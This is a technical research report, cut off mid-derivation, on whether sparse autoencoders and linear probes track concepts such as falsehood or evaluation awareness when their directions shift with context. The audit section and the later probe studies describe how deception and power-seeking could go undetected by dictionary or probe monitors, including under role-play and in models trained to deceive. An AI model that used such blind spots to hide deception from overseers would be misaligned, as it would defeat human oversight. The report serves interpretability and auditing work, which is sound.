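# Do sparse autoencoders capture concepts whose directions change with context?

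## Sparse dictionaries and the assumption of fixed directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states (lists of numbers) of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can name. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each state as a sum of a few of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer, a much simpler version of the architecture behind today's language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.

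The SAEs in these papers all give each dictionary entry one direction, whatever the surrounding text. This is convenient, but the assumption that a concept keeps the same direction across contexts may be wrong. If the direction for "this statement is false" differs between a chemistry exam and a role-play, for example, a dictionary of fixed directions may miss the concept in one setting or split it among several entries, and someone using the dictionary to check the model may never notice.

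### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, the token's activation. In a transformer the layers share a running vector per token, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes one layer's step, in simplified form, as a sum of three terms:

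$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ is a token's activation before the layer and $x_{\text{new}}$ is its activation after it. The MLP term transforms each token's vector separately. The attention term brings in context from other tokens, so "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

Single coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small model in which one neuron (one coordinate of a layer) is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) splits this hypothesis into two properties,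 linearity and decomposability. Linearity means that an activation is a weighted sum, $x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$, where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Decomposability means that the meaning of each part does not depend on the values of the others. It gets less attention than linearity, but it is the property that context could violate.

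In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a model uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature found to lack a linear direction can be treated as one the claim doesn't cover. They propose stating the claim for one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset. Specifying the dataset takes context into account, since evidence that a direction works on encyclopaedia sentences supports the claim only for encyclopaedia sentences.

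A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, and models seem to use many more concepts than that. Superposition is the name for storing more concepts than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case, three unit directions at 120° to one another in a plane:

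$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative numbers to zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without loss, as long as only one is present at a time. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

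Trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network learned to represent the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must recover them.

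### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large pile of activations. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an SAE takes an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

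The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $M$ numbers, one for each latent, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each of these by a column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The columns $d_i$ form the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero value on a token. Many researchers use "feature" for what this report calls a latent. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms because it needs to be shown that an SAE's latents match the model's own features.

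Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ for using many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. The early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths. It works, but it also biases the strengths downwards, since a weaker latent costs less even when it fires on exactly the same tokens. An L0 penalty counts active latents and ignores how strong they are.

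The common variants differ mainly in $\sigma$, the rule that decides which latents fire:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 dictionary, keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so L0 is a setting and the loss needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU keeps a value, unchanged, only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

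Dictionary sizes range from thousands of latents to tens of millions. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of the 2023 work, describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. They call their set of features incomplete. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. They trained the dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens, so its training data included no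 long conversations.

### One token by hand

Take the three directions at 120° as a dictionary of width three, and let the encoder use the same directions with no biases. On some token, concept 1 (say, "this text is in French") is present at strength 2 and concept 2 ("this statement is false") at strength 0.8. The activation is

$$x = 2v_1 + 0.8v_2 = (1.6,\ 0.69)$$

The encoder's three dot products are 1.6, −0.2 and −1.4. ReLU turns these into 1.6, 0 and 0, so L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is (1.6, 0). It misses by (0, 0.69), a squared error of 0.48. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ adds 0.16, which makes the loss 0.64.

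Latent 2 does not activate, although its concept is in the sum with strength 0.8, because the overlap with the French direction lowers its dot product by 1.0, to below zero. A slower procedure that searched for the sparsest sum would still recover both strengths, because 2 and 0.8 are the only positive strengths that build (1.6, 0.69) from at most two of the three directions. The encoder misses the second concept because it uses only one dot product per latent.

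If the strength of concept 2 rises to 1.5, the dot products become 1.25, 0.5 and −1.75, and latent 2 fires weakly in the ReLU version. A TopK version with $k = 1$ would still drop it, as would a JumpReLU version with a threshold of 0.6. A trained encoder has its own weights and biases and will usually do better than this toy example, but the choice of $\sigma$ still matters. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each variant limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary for ReLU and JumpReLU, and closer to a wedge for TopK. If a concept lies outside the shapes a variant allows, no latent fires for it.

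### What the decoder holds fixed

In the decoder's sum, the input $x$ appears only inside $f_i(x)$, so the column $d_i$ is the same for every token in every context. Context can change how strongly a latent activates, or whether it activates at all, but not its direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that SAEs "fundamentally assume" that the meaning of internal representations stays consistent over a context.

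The fixed-direction restriction applies to individual latents, not to concepts. If falsehood has one direction in exam answers and another in role-play, a wide dictionary can hold a latent for each and reconstruct both well. (Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, can look similar.) Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary handles context properly. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly but have no structure. The training data can also cause problems. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. If the training text shows a concept in only one setting, the dictionary may therefore fail to separate the concept from that setting.

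Discussions of context and SAEs often conflate three claims. The first is that activations vary with context. This is always true, because attention mixes other tokens into every vector, and it is no objection to a dictionary. The second, about the model, is that a concept's direction varies with context, so that the same concept moves the activation in different directions in two different texts. The third, about an SAE latent and the label someone gave it, is that the latent's meaning varies with context. For example, a latent labelled "false statements" might respond to something else in another kind of text, or pushing the activation along its direction might have a different effect on the output there.

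A latent's response to a concept can vary with context even when the concept's direction is fixed. In the worked example, $v_2$ stays fixed, but latent 2 responds to a falsehood of strength 0.8 in English text and does not respond to the same falsehood in strongly French text, so the label "fires on false statements" holds only in English. Conversely, a concept's direction can rotate while every latent keeps a stable meaning, if one latent covers the concept in exams and another covers it in role-play.

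Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3, then replayed conversations in which a model makes odd claims about itself. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the factual answers moved to the non-factual side, while answers about general science mostly stayed where they were. They also found that pushing activations along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. This is good evidence that a fixed direction can change its meaning. It is harder to say whether the direction for factuality itself rotated or the model was playing a role in which different things count as true, though the researchers lean towards role-playing.

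### Additive effects and interactions

Take the sentences "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube flows through Madrid". The concept is "this statement is false", and what it contributes is the activation for the Madrid sentence minus the activation for the Vienna sentence, both at the last token. (A real test averages over many such pairs, since Madrid and Vienna differ in other ways as well.) Now put some other text in front of both sentences. With invented activations of two numbers each, these are the cases to tell apart:

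| Text in front | Vienna (true) | Madrid (false) | False minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Additive context effect | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Interaction, direction rotates | (4, 1) | (6, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Interaction, direction flips | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (0, −2) |

An additive context effect moves both sentences by the same vector, here (3, 1), and the concept's direction survives. An interaction changes the vector that the concept itself contributes. Write $c = 1$ for a false statement, $c = 0$ for a true one, and $k$ for the context:

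$$\text{additive:}\quad h(c,k) = b + u_k + c\,v$$

$$\text{interaction:}\quad h(c,k) = b + u_k + c\,(v + w_k)$$

The vector $u_k$ is the context's own contribution, and $w_k$ is its effect on the concept. If $w_k$ only lengthens or shortens $v$, the direction stays the same and a latent can represent the change with a higher or lower activation. Problems arise when $w_k$ rotates or reverses $v$.

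Additive effects can also stop a latent from firing, which makes diagnosis harder. For example, a latent with encoder weights (0, 1) and bias −1 fires at strength 1 on the Madrid sentence when no text precedes it. If a context adds (0, −1.5) to both sentences' activations, their difference stays at (0, 2), but the latent's pre-activation on the Madrid sentence falls to −0.5 and ReLU sets it to zero. So when a latent stops firing in a new context, its concept's direction may not have moved.

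Whether an interaction appears also depends on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Players alternate turns, so "black" coincides with "mine" on one move and with "yours" on the next. The direction for "black" therefore flips every turn, while the direction for "mine" stays fixed. A researcher who looked only for "black" would find a strong interaction in a representation that is stable when the stones are labeled "mine" and "yours".

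### Silence in an audit

A dictionary seems useful for auditing whether a model deceives its users or pursues something it shouldn't. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list auditing among the tasks that suit SAEs, mainly because a dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. When a latent fires, the auditor has some text to examine, but an inactive latent does not establish that the concept is absent. A zero could mean that the model isn't deceiving anyone, that the dictionary never had a latent for this sort of deception, that another concept masked the signal, or that the context gave deception a direction the encoder doesn't pick up. Linear probes may not solve this. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts stored in one dimension, at +1 and −1, where the best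 linear readout never explains more than half of each concept's variance, although a ReLU readout explains nearly all of it when the concepts are rare. Context is the most worrying of these possibilities for an auditor because its errors would not be random. Lampinen and colleagues saw their reversals in role-play and jailbreak-like conversations, where auditors most need accurate results.

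## Testing whether a concept's direction changes with context

An auditor can test whether a concept's direction changes with context by checking the model's activations before examining any sparse autoencoder. The test needs examples with and without the concept in each of at least two contexts, and an estimate of the noise. Several prominent results come from experiments that lack one of these, which makes them harder to interpret than they look.

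### The two-by-two design

Take the concept "this statement is false" and two contexts, A (a role-play) and B (no preceding text). Write many pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, put every statement into both contexts word for word, and record the activation at the same token and layer each time. Averaging over statements gives four vectors, $x(1,A)$, $x(0,A)$, $x(1,B)$ and $x(0,B)$, where 1 means false and 0 means true. The concept's difference vector in each context is

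$$d_A = x(1,A) - x(0,A), \qquad d_B = x(1,B) - x(0,B)$$

Subtracting one difference from the other gives the interaction:

$$I = d_A - d_B = x(1,A) - x(0,A) - x(1,B) + x(0,B)$$

For a purely additive context effect, $x(c,k) = b + u_k + c\,v$, and everything cancels:

$$I = (b+u_A+v) - (b+u_A) - (b+u_B+v) + (b+u_B) = 0$$

If context changes the concept's own vector from $v$ to $v + w_k$, then $I = w_A - w_B$.

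The invented Danube activations show the possible outcomes. With no preceding text (context B), the true sentence is at (1, 0) and the false one at (1, 2), so $d_B = (0, 2)$.

| Effect of context A | True | False | $d_A$ | $I$ | Cosine of $d_A$ and $d_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Lengthens the vector | (4, 1) | (4, 5) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | 1 |
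| Rotates it | (4, 1) | (6, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Flips it | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (0, −2) | (0, −4) | −1 |

A nonzero $I$ does not establish a rotation, because $I$ is also nonzero when context only lengthens the vector and the cosine is still 1. The design assumes that the concept exists in both contexts, which is not true of representations that a model learns from the prompt itself. The difference vectors also may not match the direction that best promotes the concept in the output.

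Purely additive effects seem to be rare. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) tested about 1,000 words, replacing a neutral frame ("Thinking of the following concept") with frames that brought out, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. An additive effect would move every word by the same vector. Instead, a word's displacement typically pointed about 38° to 50° away from the average displacement, and the largest axis of variation explained only 7 to 15% of the variance. The difference between two words' displacements is exactly $I$, with the two words as the two values of the concept. Abstract words' displacements were further from the average direction than those of concrete words, which is a little discouraging because the concepts that auditors care about, such as deception, are mostly abstract.

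In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) define the same four-term difference for a question placed before a prompt: the activation for both together, minus the activation for each alone, plus the activation for an empty input. They also measure how well one average vector reproduces the question's effect on different prompts. An error of 0 means the question adds the same vector every time, and an error of 1 means adding the average vector is no better than adding nothing. The lowest error was 0.59, in Gemma 2 9B. For a question about whether the prompt was malicious, the error was 0.97.

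So an auditor should expect $I$ to differ from zero, and the useful question is how far the concept's direction turns.

### Noise ceilings and probe transfer

Real difference vectors contain noise, which lowers their cosine even if nothing has rotated. To estimate how much, split the statements at random into two halves, compute the difference vector from each half within one context, and take the cosine of the two. If this split-half cosine is $r_A$ in context A and $r_B$ in context B, and the noise is independent, then two half-sample vectors from different contexts should have a cosine of about

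$$\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

when the concept's direction is the same in both. This is the noise ceiling. With $r_A = 0.8$ and $r_B = 0.5$ the ceiling is 0.63, so a measured cosine of 0.6 would be no evidence of rotation and a cosine of 0.2 would be fairly strong evidence. The comparison across contexts should use different statements on each side. Otherwise quirks of the individual statements appear in both vectors and push the cosine up.

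In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) ran a version of the two-by-two design on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activation behind the false response from the activation behind the true one. The angle between the resulting vectors with and without the passage was close to 90° in early layers, fell sharply towards the middle of the network, and then levelled off or rose, without ever reaching zero.

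Noise widens the angle at every layer, because each of these vectors comes from a single pair of activations and the researchers averaged the angles only afterwards. Two vectors with no truth signal would also be about 90° apart, and the researchers' probes detected truth poorly in the early layers. These angles therefore don't establish that context always rotates truth. Comparing passages is more informative, because passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced consistently larger angles than passages that agreed with it, and noise alone doesn't obviously explain the difference.

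A third measurement, probe transfer, is closer to what an auditor does in practice. It tests whether a linear probe fitted in context A and then frozen ranks statements correctly in context B. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking has reversed. Accuracy at a threshold carried over from A is a worse choice, because an additive effect can move every statement's score past the threshold without changing the ranking.

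Refitting the probe in each context and comparing the results can mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) varied one model's system prompt and tested truth probes on trials where the model was told to deceive. Probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on honest trials, but on deceptive trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The fitted direction had changed greatly between prompts, but most of the information the frozen probe used was still in the same place.

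### What makes a direction transfer

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an exact theory for the two-by-two case. Their examples are shapes and colours, where the concept is "square or circle" and the context is "red or blue". Write the concept as $s = \pm 1$ and the context as $c = \pm 1$. Any set of four class averages then has the form

$$x(s,c) = g_0 + s\,g_S + c\,g_C + s\,c\,g_{SC}$$

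The vector $g_S$ is the part of the concept that both contexts share, $g_C$ is the additive context effect, and $g_{SC}$ is the interaction. The concept's difference vectors are $2(g_S + g_{SC})$ in one context and $2(g_S - g_{SC})$ in the other, so $I = 4g_{SC}$. If $g_S$ and $g_{SC}$ are perpendicular, as the theory assumes, the cosine between the difference vectors is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|g_{SC}\|^2}{\|g_S\|^2}$$

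The additive part $g_C$ does not appear in the cosine. The cosine is 0 when the interaction is as large as the shared part and negative when the interaction is larger.

This cosine also predicts how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe points along the concept's direction in the red context, and someone tests it on blue examples after centring them. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error rate is

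$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution and $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the concept's difference vector in the blue context. Let the ratio $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2\sigma$ be 3. The error is then about 0.1% at a cosine of 1, 7% at 0.5, 50% at 0 and 93% at −0.5. If the ratio is 10, a cosine of only 0.375 still gives an error below 0.01%. A probe can therefore transfer almost perfectly between contexts whose directions are 68° apart, provided that the classes are far enough apart, and good transfer is not proof that the direction stayed put. Work on truth probes fits the general picture. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites findings that truth directions range from domain-general to domain-specific and that the geometry between probe directions predicts transfer.

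The theory also explains why some concepts end up with a shared direction. For a linear network with one hidden layer, trained until it converges,

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the ratio of interaction to shared signal in the raw inputs, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio in the training targets. If either is zero, the concept ends up with exactly one direction. Adding layers gives the targets more weight. With a cosine of 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the targets, the formulas give a final cosine of 0.68 for one hidden layer and 0.86 for six. Nonlinearities tend to reduce the cosine's magnitude, and the two families that Yang and colleagues analyse never increase it. When they removed the nonlinearity from one block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, the cosine rose for all 18 word-pair concepts they tried, such as English versus Spanish,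 but probe accuracy improved by only about one percentage point on average.

In a language model the target is the next token, and Yang and colleagues note that the interaction in such targets may not be negligible. It seems likely to be large for truth, because a false statement on an encyclopaedia's talk page is likely to be followed by a correction, while the same statement in a guru's monologue is probably followed by similar claims. If the theory carries over, a model trained on both might represent falsehood with different directions in the two settings. This extrapolates from a symmetric problem with two binary labels to a much messier one, and applying the formulas would require measuring $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$, which is hard to do for truth.

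### Thirty-six ways to announce an evaluation

A low cosine between contexts and a high split-half cosine within each appears to be strong evidence that a concept's direction rotates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a very large gap between these two cosines for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers usually find this direction by taking the mean activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, put the same task text in all of them, and computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs in ten open models.

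Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.3749, which corresponds to an angle of about 68°. The variance in the directions was 27.3% common to all framings, 39.9% specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% specific to the deployment framing.

None of this requires the concept to rotate. Each direction is an evaluation mean minus a deployment mean, so it also contains everything else that distinguishes the two texts. One evaluation framing describes an oversight team watching a live transcript, and one deployment framing describes a private chat with an ordinary person. Their difference includes surveillance, privacy and chattiness along with evaluation. Suppose that the evaluation concept contributes the same vector $v$ every time, evaluation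 framing $i$ adds its own content $a_i$, and deployment framing $j$ adds $b_j$:

$$d_{ij} = v + a_i - b_j$$

If these contents are unrelated to one another, the variance shares determine the cosines. Two pairs with no framing in common share only $v$ and should have a cosine of 0.273. Two pairs with the same evaluation framing should have $0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672$, and two with the same deployment framing $0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588$. Any given pair has 25 others with which it shares no framing, 5 that share its evaluation framing and 5 that share its deployment framing, so the average is

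$$\frac{25(0.273) + 5(0.672) + 5(0.588)}{35} = 0.375$$

This matches the measured 0.3749. A fixed concept plus the framings' own content accounts for the whole gap.

The split-half cosine could not have revealed this, because it accounts for noise from the choice of tasks but not for content that comes bundled with the concept. There was hardly any such noise, since a single task was enough to recover a framing pair's direction with a cosine of 0.9925. The experiment varies the framing and the concept together. A two-by-two design would need two versions of each framing, one saying that the session is an evaluation and one saying that it is not, with the oversight team or the private chat present in both. The concept may well rotate between those framings, but Noël's numbers can't show that it does.

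Relying on a single framing is still unreliable. By the same calculation, a direction from one pair has a cosine of only about 0.52 with the part that all framings share, and averaging over all 36 pairs raises this to about 0.83. Noël also found that larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of evaluations depending on the framing, with correlations between score and model size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

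### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues avoided the bundling problem by using the same questions before and after a conversation. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and used yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. General questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation ("Do you experience qualia?"). The researchers paired each question with both possible answers, regardless of which one the model would have given, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the general questions to find a factuality direction, then tested it on the other 10%.

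Their main statistic is the margin. If $\phi$ is the probe's score and question $i$ has a factual answer $a_i^+$ and a non-factual answer $a_i^-$, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Since $\phi$ is linear in the activation, a vector that the conversation adds to both answers cancels out of the margin, so it can't change the margin's sign. The consciousness conversation described below shifted all answers somewhat towards the non-factual side, but that shift doesn't affect the margin.

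The researchers began with a simple prompt in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for inverted answers. After the announcement and two examples, the non-factual answers scored as more factual than the factual ones, making the margin negative. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way, and both flips also appeared in Qwen3 14B. The probe might have learned to identify the answer expected in context rather than the factual answer, so the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and refitted the factuality direction. They wanted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers with or without the prompt.

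They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, which was already published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions on each conversation's topic went from positive to negative. This result was fairly stable across layers from about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first became readable. There were similar flips in a version of the consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies.

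Stories had much less effect. The factuality scores barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. The flips were also weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, though this may be because it followed the conversations less well.

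The accuracy of the model's own answers is a separate measurement:

| Questions | No preceding text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

These figures measure the model's own answers, while the margin measures how activations for supplied answers project onto a direction, so the two need not match. On opposite day, the model answered most general questions incorrectly, but the researchers could still refit a direction that separated true answers from false ones.

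The experiment is strong evidence that the relation between factuality and a fixed direction depends on context, but weaker evidence about how the concept's direction changed. The researchers projected everything onto one direction and did not compare it with directions refitted within each conversation, so a negative margin means only that the topic's average difference vector is more than 90° from the original direction. The vector might have reversed exactly, or it might have turned mostly into another part of the space, where a dictionary could have a separate latent for it.

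Their steering experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer. With no preceding text, steering along this direction pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no". After the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect as with no preceding text, even though the factuality margin had flipped there. Steering that works after one long conversation may therefore not work after another.

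### Whether truth rotated or the role changed

The flips may also have occurred without the direction moving, if it always represented something like "true according to whoever is speaking". A chakra guru agrees with everyone else about sound in a vacuum but not about chakras, which would explain why the scores flipped on the chakra questions and not on the general ones. If the direction for truth as a whole had rotated, the scores on the general questions should have changed too. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the factuality scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved most of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. Both results are easier to explain if the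 direction represents what is true according to the model's current role.

Jayabahu demonstrates the underlying problem with a simple game in which a model should report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to predict one is identical to a probe fitted to predict the other. On rival trials, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must sum to 1. In one model trained to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, so the bit was still readable, though possibly as a copy of the prompt, which stated it.

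Adding opposite-day questions to the training data is a remedy of this kind. It separates "factual" from "the answer that the instructions call for", but not from "what this speaker takes to be true", because someone who plays opposite day still knows the right answers. That last label matches "factual" on all of the training questions and differs only later, for instance when the guru starts talking about chakras. There is a similar ambiguity between facts about the world and claims that the supplied text supports. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws this distinction. It takes probes fitted on standalone facts and tests them on questions about a passage, where an answer that follows the passage counts as correct even if the passage is false.

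Evidence from political personas also suggests that roles affect truth probes. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and rebuilt 33 semantic axes, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative, within each persona. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. Each axis is a difference within a persona, so an additive persona effect would cancel, and at least one of the two axes must have changed direction. Most of the geometry was stable, however, and kind–cruel stayed close to good–bad under both personas.

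Kozlowski and colleagues then trained classifiers on uncontroversial statements with no persona and applied them to contested political claims. Linear probes and a classifier built on eight SAE latents both gave politically slanted ratings of truth, so the problem also affects SAE dictionaries. We would expect this slant if "true" partly means "true according to the current role".

The main evidence against this reading comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light. The system prompt made the model identify as the character every time, but truth-probe scores for the character's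 beliefs shifted only slightly and did not flip. The direction that separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. If the truth direction tracked what the role asserts, the two directions should have overlapped substantially.

Several differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement. A prompt to play Darwin is an open pretence, closer to the stories that barely affected Gemma than to a long conversation in which the model appears to have made the claims itself. Whether the aether exists is also a settled question, unlike election fraud or machine consciousness. Where the readings were taken may matter too. Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs at the end of a statement in the user's turn, although they got similar results when the model made the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues took theirs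 just before the model's reply, where persona effects were largest. The alignment of their axes changed about half as much when they averaged over the whole prompt.

The role-based reading still seems to explain the flips in Gemma better, but it doesn't explain truth directions in general. Clearer cases of rotation come from training rather than context. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.58 between truth directions before and after a kind of narrow fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned. The cosine averaged 0.40 after an intensive form of character training, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers.

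Their historical statements include both true and false claims, and a character accepts some of each and rejects the others. A test with the same four kinds of claim could settle the question for Gemma. Someone could write them for the chakra conversation and compute two difference vectors, one between true and false claims and one between claims the guru accepts and claims the guru rejects. If the accepted–rejected direction stays near its noise ceiling across contexts while the true–false direction flips, then the stable concept is the guru's opinion, as "my stone" was the stable concept in the Othello model. The latent would then have a consistent meaning, but because it would follow the current role's opinion, an auditor could not use it to tell when that role is wrong.

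## Predicting what a dictionary does with a direction that changes

Suppose the two-by-two test shows that a concept's direction changes with context. A sparse autoencoder can use only fixed directions, but it can arrange them in several ways, some of which give a lower training loss than others. We can use a little algebra to predict which one training should favour. The numbers in the derivation are illustrative and describe an idealised concept, not a measured one.

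### One concept in two contexts

Let the concept add a unit vector to the activation, $v_A$ in context A and $v_B$ in context B, and add nothing when it is absent. The contexts are equally common, other latents handle everything else in the activation, and the cosine between the vectors is $c = 0.375$, an angle of 68°. (Noël's evaluation framings differed by about this much on average, although a fixed concept could explain that gap.)

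The dictionary could use one latent that points halfway between the two vectors, $d = (v_A + v_B)/\|v_A + v_B\|$. Its best strength in either context is $d \cdot v_A = \sqrt{(1+c)/2} = 0.83$, which leaves a squared error of

$$1 - \frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1-c}{2} = 0.3125$$

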